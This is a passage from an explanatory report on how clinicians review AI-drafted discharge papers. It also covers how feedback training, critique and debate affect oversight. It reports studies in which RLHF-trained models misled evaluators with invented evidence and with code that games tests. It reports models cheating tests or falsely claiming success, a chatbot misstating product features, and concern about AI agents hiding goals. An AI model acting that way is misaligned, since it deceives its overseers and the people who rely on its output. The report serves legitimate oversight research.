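| Errors in the papers they read | 300 | 165 |
| Catch rate on those papers | 43% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 130 | 132 |
| Errors in papers nobody reads | 0 | 135 |
| Wrong papers sent out | 170 | 168 |
| Time, at 1 or 12 minutes per paper | 167 hours | 200 hours |

The two plans catch almost the same number of errors for similar effort, but this assumes a higher catch rate for the flagged papers. That assumption is plausible because the clinician has more time for each paper and because errors make up 16.5% of the flagged papers, compared with 3% of all papers. If the catch rate is below 79%, checking the flagged papers catches fewer errors than reading everything. At 60%, it catches only 99 errors.

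The mix of errors matters just as much. If 100 errors were unstable and 200 were consistent, flagging at the same rates would capture 80 of the unstable errors and 10 of the consistent ones, and the clinicians would catch only 72 of the 300. This could happen at a hospital that upgrades to a model with more consistent errors, even if its procedures stay the same.

The two plans also miss different errors. When clinicians read everything, they have some chance of noticing a consistent error. Under the second plan, 95 of the 100 consistent errors and 40 unstable ones go out unread. A random selection of 1,000 papers would have included about 10 of the consistent errors, compared with 5 under the second plan, because a model that repeats the same mistake on every run looks unusually reliable.

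### Reading some of the papers nobody flagged

The hospital can partly close this gap by adding a random sample of unflagged papers to the clinicians' pile. The 9,000 unflagged papers contain 135 errors, so a sample of 300 would contain four or five. Clinicians would catch about four of them in 60 hours, but they would catch about 40 errors if they spent the same time on flagged papers.

Reading the sample is worth the time because consistent errors tend to come in groups. Suppose 30 of the 95 errors in unread papers have the same cause, such as the model always leaving out the repeat blood test that a certain drug requires. A clinician has about a 56% chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 300, and about a 92% chance in a sample of 900. Once she finds one, the hospital can search for every patient on that drug, correct the other papers and add a rule that flags such cases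 in future. With a smaller sample, she would still find one eventually, since each new batch of 10,000 papers gives her another chance.

The food-assistance programme already works partly like this. The US government requires states to review a random sample of cases in depth, and auditors interview the households again, so they can find undisclosed income that does not appear in the file. Chohlas-Wood also trained the risk score on these reviews, since it could not have been trained on errors that nobody had found.

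The sample has to be random, because clinicians who pick papers that look odd will pass over fluent ones with nothing visibly wrong. They also shouldn't be told which papers were flagged. A clinician who knows a paper is unflagged will expect an error only 1.5% of the time and may read it less carefully. If the 300 papers are mixed in with the 1,000 flagged ones, about 13% of the combined papers contain an error, and the clinician has the same reason to check each one.

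## Arranging the screen and the order of work

After the hospital decides which drafts a clinician will read, it has to decide what she sees and in what order. The software could show the draft immediately, or only after she has noted what she expects to find in it. It could also show the model's reasons, a confidence score or links to the chart. Some of these additions can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

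### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they can rely on the AI. Its use against overreliance on AI goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In that online experiment, participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to think first, for example by making their own choice or waiting for the suggestion to appear.

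| Share of answers | No AI | AI shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |

Having to think first raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, though people with no AI did much better still on the same questions. The overall score barely changed, so the people who had to think first must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. If so, making people think first reduces total mistakes only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

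That threshold is very rough, because a 5-point loss could easily be due to chance. The loss should also be smaller at the hospital, where a clinician can check the chart before changing a correct dose. But only 3% of the hospital's drafts contain a consequential error, so even a small loss on the other 97% would matter.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. All 48 had read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The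 other half classified each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the share of AI errors that people caught. People who judged first caught 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

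This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong answers.

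The experiment shows that people can form a good judgement and then abandon it. In the group that judged first, people's answers before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their final answers got worse. They also became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

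Other research seems to favour having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer either before or after their own first attempt. The study called a participant deferential if she was right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, showing the AI's answer first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

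Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either population. The measure of deference is also crude, because each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong, and so being counted as deferential.

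These findings conflict less than they appear to. Judging first gives a reviewer an answer of her own, which makes it harder to copy the model's without thinking. When the two answers differ, she may still defer to the model if she believes it is better than she is, as many people did with the heart sounds, or reject good advice if she is sure of herself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, warns that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

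The participants in the heart-sound experiment had no good way to settle a disagreement because they could only replay the same recording. The hospital's clinicians usually have a chart to check, so the software could keep a clinician's first answer on the screen, show where it differs from the draft, and open the relevant chart entry before she chooses between them. This ought to work better than asking her to think again, though none of these experiments tested it.

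A complete first judgement would mean writing the discharge paper, which takes 20 minutes, but the hospital could ask for much less. Before the draft opens, the clinician could note the main diagnosis, any drug changes, allergies and the tests that someone must follow up. If this took two minutes, it would add 333 hours for 10,000 papers. The notes would be most useful for catching omissions, because they would remind her what to look for in the draft. A doctor who has treated the patient could write them most easily.

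### Explanations

Having the model explain its predictions may not help the reviewer catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI model. According to an outside researcher interviewed by MDedge, a medical news site, the predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

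Later experiments suggest why. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. On average, then, they helped:

**0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points**

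This average is misleading for the hospital. Explanations helped the students by persuading more of them to accept correct answers, but a clinician already accepts nearly all correct drafts, so explanations can't help her much in that way. If they also persuade her to accept wrong drafts, her catch rate falls.

The trial by Teng and colleagues was less favourable still, since only the misleading explanations had a significant effect. With 111 students in three groups, though, it may have been too small to detect a benefit of 6 points. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence was also no guide to which of their answers were right. A reviewer in that position can't rely on feeling doubtful to know when to open the chart.

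Experience may protect against this. In Xu and colleagues' study, a wrong answer with a written explanation lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points for a wrong answer shown only with a confidence score. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever the explanation. Xu, the lead author, said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians were also so rarely right without help that their accuracy had little room to fall.

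The most favourable evidence comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw the single diagnosis.

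Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on who followed which advice suggest a different conclusion.

| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
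| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 showed its reasoning as when it gave only a single diagnosis. They did better with the reasoning mainly because they followed more of the right diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. They still did better with the reasoning in one analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. Another analysis found no significant effect, but it was limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, which left out cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

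Radiologists were worst at catching errors when they saw the ranked list, which is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a radiologist may choose among them without asking what is missing. A hospital that offers its clinicians a choice of wordings or diagnoses could have the same problem.

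*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly reports, in its summary of earlier research, that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but not necessarily how well they tell good advice from bad. An explanation is more useful for review when it contains a fact the clinician can check quickly. She can check the dates of the first dose of a new drug and the first abnormal blood test against the chart, but "The kidney injury is probably due to the new drug" gives her nothing to look up. The hospital could therefore ask the model to give the two or three findings its conclusion depends on, with dates, and to leave out persuasive prose.

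### Confidence displays

A general warning is the simplest way to express doubt, but it contains no information about the particular draft under review. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026) reports that such a warning failed in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. A confidence score varies from draft to draft, so it could help a clinician decide which drafts to check more closely.

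A high score can also tell her where to relax. Suppose the software marks some drafts as doubtful, and these contain 200 of the hospital's 300 errors. The clinicians, who used to catch 43% of errors everywhere, now catch 60% in the marked drafts and 15% in the others. In total they catch

**200 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.15 = 135**

errors, only five more than before. If a newer model made 100 errors in marked drafts and 200 in unmarked ones, the clinicians would catch just 90, and the display would have made the review worse. Confidence displays therefore do most harm when the model is confidently wrong, because they discourage checking exactly where it is needed.

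Little direct evidence shows how large this effect is. In Xu and colleagues' study, the 14.6-point fall in the public's accuracy occurred with the model's confidence score on the screen, so the score didn't prevent overreliance. But no group saw the AI's answer without a score, so it is unclear whether the score reduced or increased overreliance. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction and score, but their advantage over clinicians who also saw a written explanation could easily be due to chance.

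A published accuracy figure is a confidence display too, and it can go out of date. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had read that the system was 96% accurate, and nothing on the screen corrected this as the answers got worse. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators to help people notice a malfunction, but these would help only if the malfunction also lowered the displayed confidence. If a new laboratory system swapped two columns of results, a model could read the wrong numbers every time with no drop in confidence.

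The hospital can reduce the risk by marking individual items instead of scoring whole drafts. If the dose is 50 mg in six runs and 5 mg in four, the software could highlight the dose and show both values, so the clinician knows what to check and why. The software should not put a green tick beside items on which all the runs agree, because a consistent error would get one too. Even without ticks, the clinician may assume that an item without a highlight is correct, much as the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked, so highlighting can't replace a routine check of the drugs against the chart.

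### Links to the source

A source link connects a statement in the draft to the passage in the record that is supposed to support it. Unlike a confidence score, it gives the clinician evidence from outside the model's output. She can click on a dose and see its entry in the drug chart without searching for it. If links cut the time for comparing the drugs with the chart from three minutes to one and a half, the hospital would save 250 hours on 10,000 papers, or could use that time to check other facts.

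However, a link may lead to a real passage that doesn't support the draft, just as lawyers have cited genuine court cases for propositions the cases don't support. It may also lead to a passage that is out of date. If the ward reduced a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg during the patient's stay, a draft with the old dose could link to the old prescription, and a clinician who followed the link would find an exact match. For drugs, the link should therefore open the current list, with earlier doses visible, instead of the sentence the model drew on. Links also help only if someone opens them, and a draft full of links may look as if somebody has already checked it.

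Links also don't help reviewers find missing content, since a sentence that isn't in the draft can't have a link. This is a serious gap for discharge papers. At NYU Langone Health in New York, Zaretsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries in plain language for patients, and two physicians reviewed each one. Eighteen of the 100 reviews raised a safety concern, mostly about something the new version had left out. Source links would have helped the physicians with the invented statements they found, but not with most of their safety concerns. Omissions were also the larger problem in the AI-written notes that Asgari and colleagues studied.

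A short fixed panel beside the draft could show the patient's allergies, current drugs and pending tests, copied from the record without passing through the language model. The clinician could check the draft against it in a minute or so. This is more practical than reversing the links to highlight every passage in the record that the draft doesn't use. Highlighting would also reveal an omitted allergy, but most of a hospital record doesn't belong in a discharge paper, so she would have to search pages of highlighted text for perhaps one important line. The panel can't show an allergy that nobody recorded, or an important fact that falls under none of its headings.

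The table shows which errors each design can help a clinician see. No design replaces attentive reading or helps with errors the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognize.

| Design | Errors it can expose | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician notes the key points before the draft opens | Missing content; conclusions that differ from her own | Errors she would also make; right answers she gives up when the draft disagrees |
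| Explanation limited to dated, checkable findings | Some wrong conclusions that she could otherwise find only by redoing the work | Wrong conclusions drawn from correct findings |
| Highlights on items that vary between runs | Unstable errors, such as a dose that changes | Consistent errors |
| Links from statements to the record | Wrong content that one source would reveal | Missing content; outdated entries; misread passages if she doesn't open the link |
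| Fixed panel copied from the record | Missing allergies, drugs and pending tests | Anything unrecorded or outside the panel's headings |

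## Reviewing work the reviewer could not do unaided

A well-designed screen can show a clinician the evidence, but she still has to know what it means. If the model interprets a rare genetic result, a ward doctor can read the laboratory report beside it and still not know whether the interpretation is correct. Her approval is then weak evidence that the draft is right. Approvals like hers do further harm if a developer uses them to train the next version of the model, because the training tends to remove only the errors people notice.

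### How training on approval selects for hidden errors

The usual way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well.

Suppose the hospital's supplier trains its model on the clinicians' corrections. In 10,000 drafts, the clinicians catch 80% of the 100 errors that are easy to notice and 25% of the other 200. If training cuts each group by its catch rate, 20 and 150 errors remain. The average catch rate falls from 43% to

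**(20 × 0.80 + 150 × 0.25) / 170 = 31%**

although no clinician has become less careful. After n rounds of such training, a group that began with E errors and has catch rate c still contains E(1 − c)ⁿ of them. The average therefore drifts towards the rate for the errors that are hardest to see. A second round would bring it down to 27%.

Patients are still better off after the first round, since the number of wrong papers that go out falls from 170 to about 117. But the number of corrections falls from 130 to about 54. A manager who judged the new model by the number of corrections would think errors had fallen by 59%, when the number reaching patients had fallen by 31%.

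The calculation assumes that training neither fixes errors nobody noticed nor creates new ones. Training may fix some unnoticed errors, because a model that learns to copy doses from the current drug list will also get right some doses that nobody had corrected. But it may also create new errors, because a model can earn approval by making a wrong dose look better supported as well as by giving the right dose. If 72 of the 130 removed errors came back and were as hard to see as those in the second group, more than 170 wrong papers would go out, and the training would have made matters worse.

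### Whether feedback training makes models more misleading

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the reviewers knew whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

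Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct. People also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
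| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only cases the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which cases it got wrong. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first test.

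However, the training had a serious flaw. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the software cut the passages so short that the question-answering model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of answering correctly and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

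Chandna and his colleagues fixed one of the three set-ups. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose software had cut short about 35% of the problems. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

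The human results hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the reward in that training had almost no connection to the truth. A supplier would come fairly close to this if its raters judged discharge papers without opening the chart. If the raters checked every dose, the easiest way for the model to earn approval would be to give the right one. The size of the effect therefore can't be assumed to hold for models trained with better information.

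In a later experiment, reported in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. This avoided the missing-information problem for the chatbot, which could see a table of every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given once the shopper had found out whether the purchase met their requirements. A language model played the shopper during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

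| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People could not tell which adviser was worse until they knew what they had bought. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution he needed, when neither did. The models were small and the training feedback was artificial, but the result supports the selection argument in its most plausible case, when the person giving approval can't check the facts. The hospital's supplier would do better to train on drafts that someone has compared with the chart than on signed drafts.

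Training can also make outputs easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify. People working under time pressure found these solutions easier to check too, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026).

### When human judgement is part of the problem

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute extend the selection argument to scientific research. They consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making sure that AI systems behave as people intend. The agents and their human colleagues would estimate how likely the next, more capable model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent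 is sabotaging the work.

They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but it may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't define a bus precisely, but they agree on whether a photograph contains one. Supervision fails when human judgement is also systematically flawed, as it may be when researchers judge how much they can learn about a more powerful model from an experiment on a weaker one. In most sciences, later experiments correct such misjudgements, but here the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

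People make these misjudgements too, so the argument also depends on reasons to expect that an agent's errors will be harder to find than a person's. The evidence for those reasons is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models present bad work as good | Measured: on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples |
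| Training on approval leaves the errors people miss | Follows from simple assumptions, with experimental support mainly from small models and raters who lacked the facts |
| Models make errors unlike human ones | Models fail some short questions that people find easy, but for research Bowkis and colleagues rely on examples |
| Models share errors with one another | Measured on multiple-choice questions; the size of the effect on a body of research is unknown |
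| Important results will rest on arguments people can't follow | Conjecture about future systems |

Bowkis and colleagues give several examples of errors a human researcher would be unlikely to make. In one, an agent writes a test for secret scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model being tested. A reviewer might well miss this because she would have no habit of looking for it. They acknowledge that many errors current models make are fairly easy to catch, but their claim is about what happens as tasks get harder.

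A reviewer who checked studies one at a time could find each of them sound and still accept a conclusion that was far too confident, by treating their results as independent. Suppose that ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the new model is safe as if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would raise the odds of safety to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all ten depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

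Any large body of evidence has this problem, and AI makes it worse, mainly through volume and the errors that models share. How much worse is unknown. To find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on questions experts can already answer, and having one team hide errors in a set of research papers for another team to find.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors could not reliably judge unaided. Researchers usually test these methods as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, by giving a supervisor who lacks some knowledge a question whose answer someone else knows. Critique and debate are the methods most directly relevant to a human reviewer.

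### Critique

A critique, meaning a written account of what is wrong with an output, can help a reviewer because checking a reported fault is often easier than finding it. A ward doctor might never think to question a dose, but if a critic says it is too high for the patient's kidney function, she can look up the patient's kidney function and the dose recommended for it.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues reported similar help with computer code in 2024. The models also invented problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to critique. A hospital that upgraded both the model that writes its drafts and the model that critiques them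 might therefore gain less than it expected.

More recent AI critics find many errors but still tend to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI set-ups, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. All 11 together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

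Combining different systems helped much more than rerunning the same one. The general-purpose models found 91 errors between them, but running each three times uncovered nothing new. Similarly, rerunning a drafting model does not expose the errors it makes consistently.

The total of 93 overstates what a reviewer would gain, because someone has to read the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each paper. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. If an expert needed five minutes to assess each comment, one paper would take more than four hours. A language model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked its decisions.

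Litvak's critics faced a harder task with omissions than a critic at the hospital would. They saw only the altered paper, which lacked the deleted sentence. A critic that could read both the discharge paper and the patient's record would at least have the allergy somewhere in its input. Even so, Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document, even with both the full and shortened versions.

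The benefit to the hospital depends on how many errors the critic finds, how often the clinician confirms them and how many the clinician would have caught anyway. Take the 200 errors she catches only 25% of the time. Suppose a critic flags half of them and she correctly acts on 80% of those flags, so the critic leads her to 40% of the errors. If the two ways of catching an error are independent, her catch rate becomes

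**1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.50 × 0.80) = 55%**

and she catches 110 of the 200 instead of 50. If the critic mostly finds the errors she would have caught herself, the rate could be as low as 40%, or 80 errors. Against this, a false alarm on one in ten of the 9,700 correct drafts would give the clinicians 970 groundless objections to check. At five minutes each, that would take 81 hours, and every objection would be another chance to change a correct draft into a wrong one.

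### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judge. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaws herself. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, telling the truth should be the best strategy for systems trained to win.

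Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story. The judge, who had not read it, had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn and support their case with short quotations, which the software verified. Each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

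For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, an arrangement called consultancy. The researchers assigned the expert to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The judges' errors give some reason to think debate would improve with better debaters. In 46% of their errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of their errors after consultancies, the expert had successfully obscured the evidence. More skill should reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

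Khan and colleagues found gains from debate in 2024, again with judges who could not see the passage. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains or none when weaker models judged stronger ones on tasks where the judge often had all the information. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the benefit in the earlier experiments came from debaters revealing evidence rather than from judges getting better at weighing it. A ward doctor with a rare genetic result usually has trouble weighing the evidence, because she can see the report but can't interpret it.

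In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 debated by GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser, assigned a side at random, left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

The average for the single adviser conceals two large effects. Combining the results for participants who began by agreeing and disagreeing with the adviser, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held for an adviser that was right a share p of the time, it would do as well as debate when

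**0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70**

which gives p = 0.70. People would therefore judge more claims correctly with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. Most products would aim to be. Debate protects people from a bad adviser, but they pay for this by losing some of the benefit of a good one.

That cost would be very high if the hospital used debate on every draft. Suppose one model defended each discharge paper, another attacked it, and the clinician picked the right side 84% of the time, whichever it was. She would catch 84% of the errors but wrongly side with the attacker on 16% of the correct drafts:

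**10,000 × [0.03 × 0.16 + 0.97 × 0.16] = 1,600**

wrong papers would go out, compared with 300 if nobody reviewed them at all. A sensible clinician would do better than this, because she would know that most drafts are right and would demand strong evidence before overruling one. The judges in these experiments had no such reason to favour either side. Debate is better suited to cases that are already in serious doubt. If two models disagree about a dose and each is equally likely to be right, a judge with 84% accuracy cuts the chance of error from 50% to 16%.

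### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that is closer to review. A model proposes its own answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. Neither model is randomly assigned an answer to defend, and the judge can see the whole problem. The judges were all AI models, so the results only suggest what might happen with human judges.

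The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Adding the critic improved three of them by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, but it did not improve the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined from trials without a critic, compared with 16% to 31% with one.

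Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions succeeded or failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the drop in checking resembles the one seen in people when a machine offers advice. Before adopting a critic, the hospital could test both conditions by finding out whether the critic detects planted errors that clinicians miss, and whether clinicians open the chart when the critic objects or just accept the objection.

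Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, so a single critique may help as much as a full debate, with less work. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether longer debates would help in training.

Neither method seems likely to keep working indefinitely as AI systems grow stronger. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared oversight in four kinds of game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.

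### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate requires the honest side to show the judge where a false argument goes wrong, which it sometimes can't do. Suppose two models debate whether a patient with failing kidneys can take the standard dose of a drug. One presents a 100-step calculation, from the patient's blood tests to the amount of the drug left in the body after a week, and concludes that the dose is safe. The other has trial results that contradict this, which give good reason to think a step is wrong, but it can't find which one. The judge examines several steps, and each looks reasonable.

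This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. If each step is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole calculation is right is

**0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%**

so the argument is probably wrong even though every part of it looks convincing. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a correct calculation might have just as many steps and look just the same. The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Producing a flawed argument may take it little effort, while finding the flaw could take its opponent far more, so in this case lying is easier than refuting a lie.

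Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have published two formal replies. One of them, doubly-efficient debate (2023), limits the honest side's computation to an amount that grows manageably with the size of the problem, and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from having exponentially more. This helps when the honest side can work through the problem itself and compare its steps with its opponent's. In the kidney example, the honest side has only trial results that point to a different conclusion, so it has no steps to compare.

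Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses that situation more directly. One side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then challenge a probability it considers wrong. The estimator can therefore express a small doubt about each of the 100 steps without locating the error.

The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in those probabilities must not change the conclusion. The kidney calculation is not stable. Raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the probability of the whole from 37% to 90%, and no judge could reliably tell 99% from 99.9% for a single step. The prover would have to find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

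### What the proofs assume about the human judge

A proof about debate shows that the truth wins if certain conditions hold, and one of those conditions always concerns the person judging.

| Analysis | What it offers | What it assumes about the human |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate proposal (2018) | The truthful side wins if lies are harder to tell than to refute | She judges each small question correctly |
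| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | An honest side with modest computing power can beat a far stronger dishonest one | Her judgements define what is correct, and the protocol needs only a few |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | An honest side can win without locating the flaw, if the argument is stable | Her judgements of the smallest claims are correct |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | A limit on how often she accepts a false claim, whatever the model says | She can make mistakes, but no more often than a known rate |

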